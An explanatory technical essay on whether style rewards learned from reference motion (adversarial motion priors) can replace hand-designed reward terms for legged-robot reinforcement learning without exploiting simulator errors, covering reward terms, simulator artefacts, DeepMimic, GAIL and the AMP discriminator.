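# Can rewards learned from reference motion replace hand-designed reward terms without simulator exploitation?

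## The question and the argument for learned style rewards

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to increase its total score over time. Engineers now routinely build walking controllers for legged robots this way. They run most of the trials in a physics simulator because a real robot falls, breaks, and cannot make thousands of attempts at once.

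The score, called the reward, has to cover both what the robot should achieve and how it should move. The goal usually fits in a line or two, but the way to move is harder to write down. Engineers have mostly handled it with a dozen or so extra terms, largely penalties, which they write and weight by hand. Since 2021, many researchers have instead learned that part of the reward from recordings of animals or people. The open question is whether the learned part can replace the hand-written terms without simulator exploitation, meaning behaviour whose high score depends on an error in how the simulator models the real world.

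### A robot dog told to walk at a given speed

The running example here comes from *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022). An operator uses a joystick to command the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate of a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog.

The controller is a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In practice, this function is a small neural network. Its inputs are the command, the joint angles and velocities, the orientation of the body, and the policy's own previous actions. Thirty times a second, it outputs a target angle for each joint.

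A target angle is not yet a force. At each joint a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a simple feedback rule that can run much faster than the policy, converts the target into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(a - \theta) - k_d\,\dot\theta$$

Here $a$ is the target angle, $\theta$ the measured angle, $\dot\theta$ the speed of the joint, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are gains. The first term acts like a spring pulling the joint towards the target, and the second like a damper resisting its motion. With a gain of 40 newton-metres per radian (an illustrative figure), a target 0.1 radians beyond the current angle produces 4 newton-metres of torque from the spring term. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that the joint never reaches the target during the motion. The leg is carrying weight, so the policy in effect sets the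 target far enough away to produce the torque it needs.

The simulator takes the torques, works out the contact forces at the feet and the acceleration of every link, moves the body forward by a small fraction of a second, and returns the new state together with a reward. In the running example the task reward, the part that specifies what to achieve, is

$$r^g = w^v \exp\left(-\|\hat v - v\|\right) + w^\omega \exp\left(-|\hat\omega - \omega|\right)$$

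where $\hat v$ and $\hat\omega$ are the commanded velocity and turning rate, $v$ and $\omega$ the actual ones, and the $w$ are weights. If the command is 1 m/s straight ahead, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s collects about 82% of the velocity part, and a robot standing still collects about 37%. Nothing in the formula mentions legs. A smooth walk and a frantic shuffle earn the same if they carry the body at the same velocity.

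Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

that is, the sum of rewards over an episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The policy's outputs include some randomness, so the simulated robots try slightly different things, and the learning algorithm shifts the network towards the actions that led to more reward than expected. This takes an enormous number of attempts. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of robots at once on a single graphics processor, and that way of working has since spread widely. Their reward also shows the usual hand-designed approach. It is a weighted sum of nine terms: some reward following the commanded velocity, others penalize joint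 torques, joint accelerations, abrupt changes of target and collisions, and one pays the robot for taking longer steps.

### From the simulator to the floor

A simulator is an approximation, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, catalogue where it falls short. Most simulators treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid, reduce contact with the ground to a few points with simplified friction, and let motors deliver the torque they receive as a command at once and in full. Few model the battery, whose voltage sags just when the robot demands most from it. These differences between the two worlds make up the reality gap. The performance gap is something else, and belongs to a particular policy:

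$$G(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

Transfer is how well a policy trained in simulation works on the real robot. Zero-shot transfer means running the policy on the robot with no further training. A small gap between simulated and real performance suggests good transfer but doesn't prove it, since a policy that falls over in both settings also has a gap near zero. The reality gap never closes completely, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy can still do well on hardware if its behaviour does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong.

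The most common way to get such a policy is domain randomization, in which the engineer trains in many simulated worlds, drawing the physical parameters afresh from set ranges. In the running example, the friction coefficient varies between 0.35 and 1.65, the body gains or loses up to a kilogram, the motor gains shift by up to 15% either way, and random shoves change the body's velocity by up to 1.3 m/s. A trick that works only at one exact friction value then stops earning reward. However, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, observe that randomization produces an average solution, not one fitted to the particular robot. Varying a friction coefficient also doesn't fix a contact model that is wrong at every value of the coefficient. Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating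 Animals*, similarly note that strategies that survive all the simulated variations may still fail on hardware because of effects nobody modelled.

### From a recording to a reward

The alternative to hand-designed terms starts from motion capture, which records the positions of chosen points on a moving body over time. A dog is not an A1, though. Its limbs have other proportions, its joints move differently, and its weight sits elsewhere. Retargeting converts the recording into joint angles for the robot. Peng and colleagues, in their 2020 work, pair points on the dog's hips and feet with points on the robot, and then solve for the sequence of robot poses $q_t$ that minimizes

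$$\sum_t \left[\sum_i \|\hat x_i(t) - x_i(q_t)\|^2 + (\bar q - q_t)^\top W (\bar q - q_t)\right]$$

where $\hat x_i(t)$ is where the dog's point $i$ was at time $t$, $x_i(q_t)$ is where the robot's matching point would be, and the last part, with weights $W$, keeps the pose from straying too far from a default stance $\bar q$. The result is the reference motion.

One way to use it is a tracking reward, which pays the robot for matching a particular reference pose at each moment. That works well for reproducing a clip, less well for a robot that has to obey a joystick. A style reward asks for less. It scores how closely the robot's movement resembles the reference motion in general, with no fixed pose to hit at a given time. In the adversarial motion prior (AMP), the method behind most of this work, a second neural network called the discriminator learns to tell transitions (pairs of successive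 states) in the reference motion from transitions the policy produces, and its output becomes the style reward. The total is then simply

$$r = w^g r^g + w^s r^s$$

with $r^g$ the task reward, $r^s$ the style reward, and two weights.

### Four premises

Escontrela and colleagues propose the style reward as a substitute for complex hand-designed rewards, and suggest that the natural movements it produces also help transfer. Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same motive in *ZEST*, a project of the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics that uses tracking rewards instead of a style reward. They argue that policies exploit the reward unless it is carefully shaped, and that motion data regularizes policies with less engineering. The argument for replacement needs four premises.

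1. Motion that a real body made is physically sound, so a policy that stays close to it cannot be relying on the simulator's errors.
2. Whatever exploitation changes about the movement shows up in the inputs of the learned reward.
3. The agent can stay close to the reference motion and still do its task.
4. This closeness is what makes the resulting policies work on real robots.

Premise 1 is attractive because reference motion already contains properties that a designer would otherwise have to list. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) write in *AMP*, the paper that introduced the method for animated characters, that natural motions "implicitly encode important properties, such as safety and energy efficiency". A more general reason for the premise is that a simulator's errors hurt a policy only if it visits states where the simulator is wrong.

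The clearest statement of that logic comes from a study that used no style reward. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robotic fish in a crude fluid model that computes thrust from the tail's instantaneous speed alone. The model therefore gives the same thrust for a large, slow stroke and a tiny, fast flutter at the same tail speed, and an unconstrained policy drifts to the flutter. To prevent this, they made the policy act through a signal generator whose frequency was capped to the band in which they had fitted the fluid model to measurements. They conclude that "a simulator need only be accurate over the motions its controller can produce".

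The argument is weaker for the robot dog than for the fish. The fish cannot leave its band, whereas a style reward only penalizes departures from the reference motion, and a large enough gain in task reward can outweigh the penalty. Maloney and colleagues had also fitted their simulator inside the band, but a recording of a dog does not show how accurate the simulator is near a dog's gait.

The retargeting formula above contains positions and angles but no forces, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot's motors can produce the resulting motion. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) lists the defects that retargeting can introduce: feet that slide along the ground or sink into it, and limbs that pass through each other. AMP also accepts clips drawn by an animator, which don't come from a real body, so for those clips premise 1 depends on the animator's judgment.

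Premise 2 concerns the inputs to the learned reward. In the running example, the reference states contain joint angles and velocities, the body's velocities, and the positions of the feet. A leg that shakes at high speed changes these values a lot, but a foot that pushes off with more grip than any real floor would give may hardly change them, because the states don't include torques or contact forces. This limitation motivates *ADP* (2026), which proposes a different kind of learned reward for humanoid robots. The paper argues that existing methods match the kinematics of a movement, its positions and velocities, whereas a robot recovering from a shove also needs the right momentum and contact with the ground.

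Premise 3 is in tension with premise 1. The reference clips in the running example show a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. The commands run from 2 m/s forwards to 1 m/s backwards, and none of the clips obviously covers walking backwards. Peng and colleagues say in the AMP paper that a character will have to deviate from its clips to do its task, so they aim to match the clips' style rather than imitate them exactly. But any deviation they allow weakens the guarantee that premise 1 was supposed to give. The range of motion that is both close enough to the clips to be sound and free enough to be useful depends on the task and the clips, so no general argument will settle how wide it is.

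If premises 1 to 3 hold, training yields a policy that does its task in simulation without exploiting the simulator. Premise 4 adds a claim about what causes success on the real robot, where other explanations are possible. Escontrela and colleagues used domain randomization alongside the style reward, so successful walking on a real robot would not by itself show which of the two was responsible. Ha and colleagues describe robots that transferred from simulation to hardware without any randomization of the dynamics, thanks to choices such as a low PD gain that keeps the joints compliant. To support premise 4, an experiment has to change only the style reward.

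### What "replace" can mean

Researchers who say that motion data replaces reward engineering do not all claim the same thing.

The strongest claim is that no hand-designed terms remain and the reward is just the sum of the task and style rewards given above. This claim would be false if even one penalty proved indispensable. On their project page, Escontrela and colleagues describe hand-designed terms as a tedious way to discourage exploitation of inaccurate simulator dynamics, and offer the style reward as an alternative that takes "minimal engineering effort".

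*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) makes the more modest claim that a small number of reward terms is sufficient for a humanoid to imitate human motion. The method uses tracking rewards, not a discriminator, but it raises the question of which other terms remain and why. Besides four tracking terms, it keeps three that restrain acceleration, velocity and changes of action. It also keeps two penalties specific to the simulator, a penalty for early termination and a bonus for staying upright.

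The weakest claim is that learned style rewards reduce the tuning that hand-designed terms need, without replacing those terms. *T-GMP* (2026), a method for humanoids on varied terrain, combines a style reward with a task reward, a regularization reward for smoothness and physical plausibility, and a reward for good footholds. According to the paper, the policy becomes much less sensitive to how the engineer weights these parts, so later training runs can reuse one set of weights with little adjustment. Testing this would require a record of how many training runs or hours of an engineer's time each approach took, or of what happens to the policy when someone deliberately sets the weights wrong, rather than a count of reward terms.

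Dropping every hand-designed term requires all four premises, and premise 2 must hold without exceptions. If the style reward's inputs omit torque, for example, an engineer can keep a torque penalty and drop the rest, which still satisfies the "fewer terms" claim. The "less tuning" claim could be true even if premise 1 were false as stated, provided the reference motion steers training towards a reasonable gait early on and leaves the penalties with little to correct.

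## What simulator exploitation is and what hand-designed terms do about it

To tell whether a policy is exploiting the simulator, keep the policy and the reward function fixed, correct the simulator, and see whether the high score survives. Write $M$ for the training simulator, $M^*$ for a corrected one, and $J_M(\pi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ earns in $M$. The loss on correction is

$$\Delta(\pi) = J_M(\pi) - J_{M^*}(\pi)$$

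and a large positive value means that the policy owed much of its score to the simulator's error. The sign matters here, whereas the performance gap defined earlier is an absolute value and hides it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a small quadruped that trotted at 0.50 m/s in simulation and 0.60 m/s on the floor. That is a gap in speed, but nobody would call it exploitation.

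Nobody has a perfect $M^*$, so engineers use substitutes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends an easy one: replay a sample of successful trajectories with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discard the behaviours that no longer succeed. Testing with a better motor model or on the robot itself is a stronger check. A failed replay suggests exploitation but doesn't prove it, since a delicate balancing motion can fail after any small change. Simulator errors can also hurt a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a case where a robot arm places a can correctly in a basket, but a false contact in the physics engine flings the can out within a single simulation step, and the benchmark counts this as the policy's failure.

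### Behaviour that passes the test

Some bad behaviour would earn just as much reward in a perfect simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Karl Sims bred virtual creatures in the 1990s by selecting those with the highest average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or crawl like snakes, but they became tall and rigid, and fell over. A real tower also moves fast as it falls, so more accurate physics would not have prevented this. The reward was under-specified because it permitted behaviour that was physically possible but unwanted. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

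Odd-looking movement can also work on a real robot. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a quadruped the size of a medium dog, to run as fast as it could. Its gait resembled a trot with long, uneven flight phases, which animals do not commonly use. The robot reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on hardware, breaking its previous speed record. Exploiting a learned reward is a separate problem from exploiting a simulator, because the error is in the reward network and would remain even if the physics were corrected.

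Under-specified rewards and exploitation often occur together in practice, because a reward for speed alone does not stop the search from using errors already in the simulator. Escontrela and colleagues list flailing limbs and high-impulse contacts as typical results of rewarding only forward velocity, and their own policy trained without style terms moved by vibrating its feet.

### Free energy from the simulator

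The clearest cases come from simulated evolution, which differs from reinforcement learning in its search procedure but also pushes towards whatever scores well.

The simplest way to compute a simulator's time steps, Euler integration, treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. For a frictionless spring oscillating at angular frequency $\omega$, with time step $h$, it gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

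so the energy $E$ grows at every step, although a real spring would gain none. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a 1 Hz oscillation gains about 0.4% per step and a 10 Hz oscillation about 39%. Fast movements therefore collect far more free energy than slow ones.

Sims's simulator originally used an Euler scheme, which worked well for ordinary motion. When he tried to evolve swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others, bred for jumping, triggered a collision bug by knocking two of their own corners together, which threw them into the air. After he fixed these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

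Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots that Nick Cheney and his collaborators evolved from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. During the resulting long steps, the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected contact and pushed them back up. Repeated many times, this made the robot vibrate and move quickly across the floor. A shorter time step stops the cells from sinking, which removes the propulsion, so the behaviour fails the test. Cheney's team added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step rule. These repairs changed the simulation and its limits on bodies, and none penalized vibration.

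### An ordinary walk with the wrong motors

A twitching creature looks wrong on video. A slow walk does not, yet it can depend just as heavily on a simulator error.

Tan and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors, using a reward for forward distance and a penalty for energy use. The physics engine's default motor model computes the torque needed to meet its control target at the end of the time step, whereas a real PD controller can use only the error it measures now. High gains can therefore be stable in simulation but make the real joint oscillate. The default simulation also had no delay, while the policy on the robot received measurements 15 to 19 milliseconds late. Training in this simulation produced a slow walking gait, and the real robot fell immediately. When the simulation included realistic delay and a motor model whose torque levels off at high current,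 training produced a gallop that reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot.

They then repeated the comparison with trotting. For each training method, they trained 100 controllers, selected the three with the highest simulated return, and ran each three times on the robot. The selected controllers from the default simulator did well in simulation but poorly on hardware, even when training included random shoves. Those from the improved simulator performed about the same in both.

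A later experiment isolates the effect of the motor model more cleanly. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained three policies for ANYmal with identical rewards and no randomization of the dynamics. The first was trained without a motor model, and the second with a neural network that predicts motor torque. For the third, they fitted each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus one overall delay, to about 20 seconds of data from the robot swinging its legs in the air. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, the robot lost control within about three seconds under the first policy, and a crane caught it. Under the other two, it settled at about 0.85 m/s.

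The definition of exploitation used here covers both the vibrating soft robots and these walking policies, since in both the score depends on the simulator's error. A narrower definition could include only cases like the soft robots, where the search found a strange behaviour because of the error, and exclude the walking policies, which merely relied on motors that do not exist. The difference between the two cases matters for premise 2 because a style reward's inputs may contain little evidence that an ordinary-looking walk needs impossible motors.

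Hwangbo and colleagues measured the error of an ideal motor model, which assumes instant and full torque. On movements from a trained policy, its torque predictions were off by 5.74 newton-metres on average, while the robot's average torque in a walking test was only 8.23. Their learned motor model was off by 0.97. Policies trained with the ideal model, or with a hand-built model that the team had tuned for over a week, could not take one step without falling.

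Even a learned motor model leaves openings. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the motor network still allowed high torques at maximum speed, which real brushless motors cannot produce. The researchers capped the simulated torque with a limit that falls in a straight line as the motor speeds up:

$$|\tau| \le c_0 - c_1|\dot\theta|$$

This removes the opportunity, whereas a torque penalty only makes it more expensive.

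Better average accuracy does not guarantee that a simulator is harder to exploit. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained policies inside neural networks that predict ANYmal's next state, then tested them in a conventional physics simulator. Every network he trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still, even though one of these networks predicted the test physics one step ahead more accurately than a previously released network that produced walking policies. He also fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced failing policies. A likely reason is that average accuracy on recorded motion is a poor measure of errors in the states a policy can learn to reach. The study used one robot model and no hardware.

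### The thirteen style terms

Hand-designed terms change which behaviors are rewarded without changing the simulator. For the robot dog, Escontrela and colleagues compared their learned reward with one they attribute to Rudin and colleagues, which has two terms for following the command and thirteen for style. The last column below groups the style terms by their likely main effect. The grouping is a judgment, and several terms could fit in two groups.

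| Style term | Quantity | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | $\lVert\tau\rVert$ | −0.00001 | Blocks simulator errors |
| Joint acceleration | $\lVert\ddot\theta\rVert$ | −0.00000025 | Blocks simulator errors |
| Change of action | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert$ | −0.01 | Blocks simulator errors |
| Torque limits | Torque beyond the limit | −0.0002 | Blocks simulator errors |
| Large contact forces | Force above a maximum | −1 | Protects hardware |
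| Collisions | Contacts other than the feet | −1 | Protects hardware |
| Lower joint limits | Angle beyond the limit | −10 | Protects hardware |
| Upper joint limits | Angle beyond the limit | −10 | Protects hardware |
| Termination | 1 if the episode ends early | −0.5 | Protects hardware |
| Vertical body velocity | $(v^z)^2$ | −2 | Taste |
| Roll and pitch rates | $\lVert\omega^{xy}\rVert$ | −0.05 | Taste |
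| Tilted body | $\lVert g^{xy}\rVert$ | −0.01 | Taste |
| Long steps | Time each foot spends in swing | +1 | Taste |

The acceleration term can stop a vibration even with a tiny weight. Suppose a robot walks with twelve joints that each swing through 0.3 radians either way, twice a second. Their peak acceleration is about 47 rad/s². If they instead shake by 0.05 radians at 20 Hz, the peak is about 790 rad/s². With the norm squared, the penalty at the peak is about 0.007 for walking and 1.9 for shaking, while the reward for following commands perfectly is 1.5. Escontrela and colleagues print the term without the square, but this is probably a misprint, because the penalty for shaking would then be less than 0.001, and Rudin and colleagues square these quantities in their own list.

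Penalizing changes in action works similarly. A simulated motor with no delay can follow a target that jumps back and forth at every step, which a real motor cannot do. Hwangbo and colleagues say that the motor network in their simulator could miss very fast dynamics, and that penalizing abrupt changes in the policy's output partly made up for this.

The hardware terms would be useful even in a perfect simulator, because a knee that strikes a step can break on the real robot. The large-force penalty also guards against bad contact models. The taste terms keep the body level and the steps long. Rudin and colleagues say they reward longer steps because they look more appealing. They also present their penalties on torque, acceleration, target changes and collisions as a matter of taste, a way to get smoother, more natural motion, but several of these penalties also keep a policy away from simulator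 errors.

If a term mainly keeps the policy from exploiting simulator errors, a more accurate simulator should make it unnecessary. Bjelonic and colleagues report that with fitted motor dynamics they needed only four terms: command-following, energy use, collisions and foot speed at touchdown. They dropped the penalties on acceleration and changes of action, though the energy term still includes squared torque and so has some of the same effect. They did not test whether adding more penalties would have prevented the failure of the policy trained without a motor model.

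### Why the weights are hard to set

The policy responds to all the weighted reward terms at once. If the torque penalty is too small, the simulated robot shakes, and if it is too large, standing still may earn more reward than walking. An engineer usually learns which has happened only after a full training run. Rudin and colleagues always got a trot, but until they tuned the weights, the robot often dragged a leg or held its body much too high or low. Hwangbo and colleagues spent about two days designing and tuning the cost function for walking. Getting up after a fall took about a week, largely because hard impacts and fast-swinging legs are difficult to express as cost terms.

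The right penalty weights can also change during training. Large penalties early on can stop a robot from discovering any gait, so Bjelonic and colleagues phase in the energy and touchdown penalties with a factor $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, typically reaching half strength after 500 training iterations. They also report that engineers habitually readjust rewards each time the real robot behaves differently from the simulation. The weights then come to encode one simulator's errors about one robot, so there is good reason to expect that they won't transfer to another robot or simulator.

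How well a hand-designed reward transfers between robots depends on how similar the robots are. Rudin and colleagues reused their reward unchanged on ANYmal B, and on ANYmal C with an arm that added 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they lowered the torque penalties and the PD gains. The two-legged Cassie needed a new reward for standing on one foot before it would walk. Bjelonic and colleagues kept three of their four weights across robots of 52 kg and 4 kg, but made the energy penalty eight times larger for the lighter one. The two teams therefore adjusted effort penalties in opposite directions for lighter robots. These penalties measure different things, but the results suggest that weight alone gives no simple rule for rescaling.

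Published weights are also a poor starting point. The list in Rudin and colleagues' own paper has seven style terms, while the other list has thirteen. Both lists give the same weight to following the commanded velocity, but the collision penalty is 1 in one list and 0.001 in the other.

### Proxies outside the reward

Tuning the reward, by hand or from data, addresses only one place where training can go wrong. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) defines a proxy as any computable quantity that steers or judges learning in place of a physical target. A proxy divergence occurs when the proxy indicates success but the target is absent. Bora argues that this happens in rewards, in the curriculum that raises task difficulty, in evaluation, and in reference motion. His examples come from one simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall, trained in four stages with a single random seed, so they show that such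 failures occur but not how often.

In the reward, he examines the usual bell-shaped score for following a velocity command. When the command is to stand still, a policy drifting at speed $v$ earns

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v)$$

where $g$ collects every other effect of drifting, such as easier balance. The bell curve is flat at zero, so any benefit that grows in proportion to $v$ makes a slow creep pay. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still earns 85% of the score, and Bora's robot did creep forward. A cost proportional to $|v|$ cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. In another case he removed a penalty on waist rotation because the settings he was copying, from a different robot, did not have one. The waist then sat at its 45-degree limit all the time, while the logged reward was higher and falls were rarer than for the corrected policy. Neither fault needs a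 simulator error, so both are cases of an under-specified reward.

The curriculum failed because it averaged the tracking error. It made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, stayed below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by about 1 radian, but the average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. The check never blocked an increase, so the difficulty rose seven times even though the robot never lifted its foot. Bora recommends using the peak error and checking directly that the foot has left the ground.

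His evaluation error arose without any optimization. He reset all the simulated robots together and pushed them at the same moment, so every push came at the same point in the stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them and a push of 2.0 m/s only 50%. Adding more robots would have made these figures more precise without correcting them. After he randomized the timing, falls while walking rose steadily from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s, averaged over four directions. A learned style reward would not have changed the curriculum or the push test.

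Reference motion adds another proxy. Bora wrote the leg-lifting motion by hand and it stayed within every joint limit, but the lifted pose put the centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding it would topple. None of the seven changes he tried to the reward, the starting states and the exploration produced a real one-legged stance. The policy kept both feet down, which was the closest it could get without falling. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of the foot. When he then played the repaired motion directly through the joints, with no learned correction, the lifted foot stayed off the ground throughout. He expects motion capture to have less of this problem, because retargeted motion roughly inherits the performer's balance.

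## How a style reward is learned from reference motion

A retargeted clip gives the joint angles that a robot should have at each moment. The obvious way to turn the clip into a reward is to compare the robot with it frame by frame. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) did this for simulated characters, and its formula became the standard tracking reward. The limits of that formula explain why AMP works so differently.

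### Tracking a single clip

The DeepMimic reward for imitation has four parts, which score joint orientations, joint velocities, the positions of the hands and feet, and the position of the centre of mass:

$$r^I = 0.65\,r^p + 0.1\,r^v + 0.15\,r^e + 0.1\,r^c$$

Each part equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the squared error grows. For joint orientations it is

$$r^p = \exp\left[-2\sum_j \|\hat q_j \ominus q_j\|^2\right]$$

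where $\hat q_j$ is the orientation of joint $j$ in the clip, $q_j$ its orientation in the simulation, and the difference between them an angle in radians. If ten joints are each off by 0.1 radians, $r^p$ is about 0.82. A single joint that is off by 0.5 radians brings it down to 0.61. The other three parts have the same form but replace the 2 with other constants, so the whole reward has eight numbers that the researchers chose by hand.

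The method tracks its position in the clip with a phase variable, which rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The policy receives the phase as an input, and the reward compares the policy's motion with the clip's frame at that phase.

AMP reuses two training techniques from DeepMimic. Reference state initialization starts each episode at a random frame of the clip, so the character sometimes begins in the middle of a backflip and can learn to land before it can jump. Early termination ends the episode, with no further reward, when the torso or head touches the ground. On the backflip, removing early termination cut the score from 0.79 to 0.38 of the maximum. Removing the random starting frames cut it only to 0.73, but the character made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of flipping. A tracking reward is therefore also a proxy, because a character can score nearly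 as well without doing the flip.

Peng and colleagues also combined a tracking reward with a task reward, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. In one task, a humanoid had to hit a target with a ball. A policy trained with both rewards succeeded in 75% of trials. One trained only to imitate a baseball pitch succeeded in 5%. One trained only on the task reward succeeded in 93%, but it ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. Adding the reference motion prevented that solution but lowered the success rate.

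Tracking becomes awkward when the robot has to do something the clip does not show. The phase advances at a fixed rate, so a character that is shoved loses reward if it pauses or takes an extra step to recover. A robot dog steered by joystick also needs different clips for different speeds and turns, and a rule for choosing which clip to compare it with. DeepMimic scored the character against every clip and kept the highest score. This worked for five clips of walking and turning, but when the motions were as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them.

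Another option is to give the policy a label for the desired clip. However, Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that such a label doesn't indicate how the motions relate, so the character can switch abruptly between them. Newer tracking methods smooth the transitions by giving the policy the reference frames or a compact code for the motion. Most of them still reward the robot for hitting a target at every step, which makes it hard to deviate from the reference when the task requires it.

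The eight constants are another problem for anyone who wants to avoid hand-designed terms. In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) had to retune the DeepMimic settings carefully when they moved from a humanoid character to a simulated model of Sony's EVAL robot. A tracking reward replaces a list of penalties with a shorter list of matching terms, but these also need weights.

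### A classifier in place of the clock

A looser test is whether a movement could have come from any point in any of the recordings. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), first used to generate images, offer a way to measure this. One network, the generator, produces images, while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator adjusts until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the generator with a policy.

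Their theory rests on the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The occupancy measure adds up how often the policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits counting for less. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert without needing a clock.

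An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, first looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon proved that these two steps are equivalent to bringing the policy's occupancy measure close to the expert's. The definition of "close" depends on how strongly the method restricts the rewards it may choose. With no restriction, the match must be exact. This is useless in practice because a finite recording omits most of the states the expert could visit, and a policy that matched the recording exactly could never visit them.

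They therefore chose a restriction that turns closeness into the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. A classifier can estimate it. In the notation of the AMP paper, where a high output means "from the recording", the discriminator solves

$$\min_D\; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

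and the policy receives the reward $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$. Training alternates between the two networks. The policy runs for a while, the discriminator updates on the new data, and the policy then updates on the new reward.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On a 3D humanoid, their learner matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. Behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's action in each state, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But the experts were trained policies, so the researchers had a record of every action.

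Motion capture does not record actions, and a dog's muscle activations would not be valid commands for a robot's motors even if someone had measured them. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) therefore trained the discriminator on states without actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) used pairs of successive states, $(s, s')$. A pair contains information that a single pose lacks, such as the direction of movement. A still image of a dog in mid-stride looks the same whether the film is running forwards or backwards.

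Switching to transitions weakens the theory in two ways. Different actions can produce nearly the same transition, so matching transitions does not determine what the motors do. The recorded transitions may also be impossible for the robot, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge in the AMP paper. The result about copying the expert exactly assumes that the expert and the learner obey the same physics. With a real dog and a simulated robot, the method can at best produce the closest match that the robot's body allows.

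Early results were also poor. According to the DeepMimic paper, motions learned with discriminators did not compare favourably with those produced by standard computer graphics methods. AMP kept the basic idea but changed much of the training.

### The AMP algorithm

AMP trains the policy on a weighted sum of a task reward and a style reward. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in all their task experiments. The rest of the method concerns how to compute the style reward $r^s$.

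Before a transition reaches the discriminator, a fixed function $\Phi$ reduces each of its two states to features like those of the robot dog: the rotation and velocity of each joint, the velocities of the pelvis, and the positions of the hands and feet. The pelvis velocities and the hand and foot positions are measured relative to the character and the direction it faces, so the same walk has the same features whether it heads north or east. The features leave out the command and any target, so the discriminator scores how the character moves regardless of where it should be going. Li and colleagues note that related methods give the discriminator windows of two to eight frames.

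The discriminator $D$ is a neural network with a single number as its output. Peng and colleagues train it by regression, with a target of 1 for reference transitions and −1 for the policy's:

$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[(D-1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(D+1)^2\right] + \frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\|\nabla_\phi D\|^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the features of both states in the transition. The first two terms come from work on image generation by Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. They argued that the usual logarithmic loss gives almost no gradient for some generated images that are still far from the real ones, whereas a squared error keeps moving those images closer.

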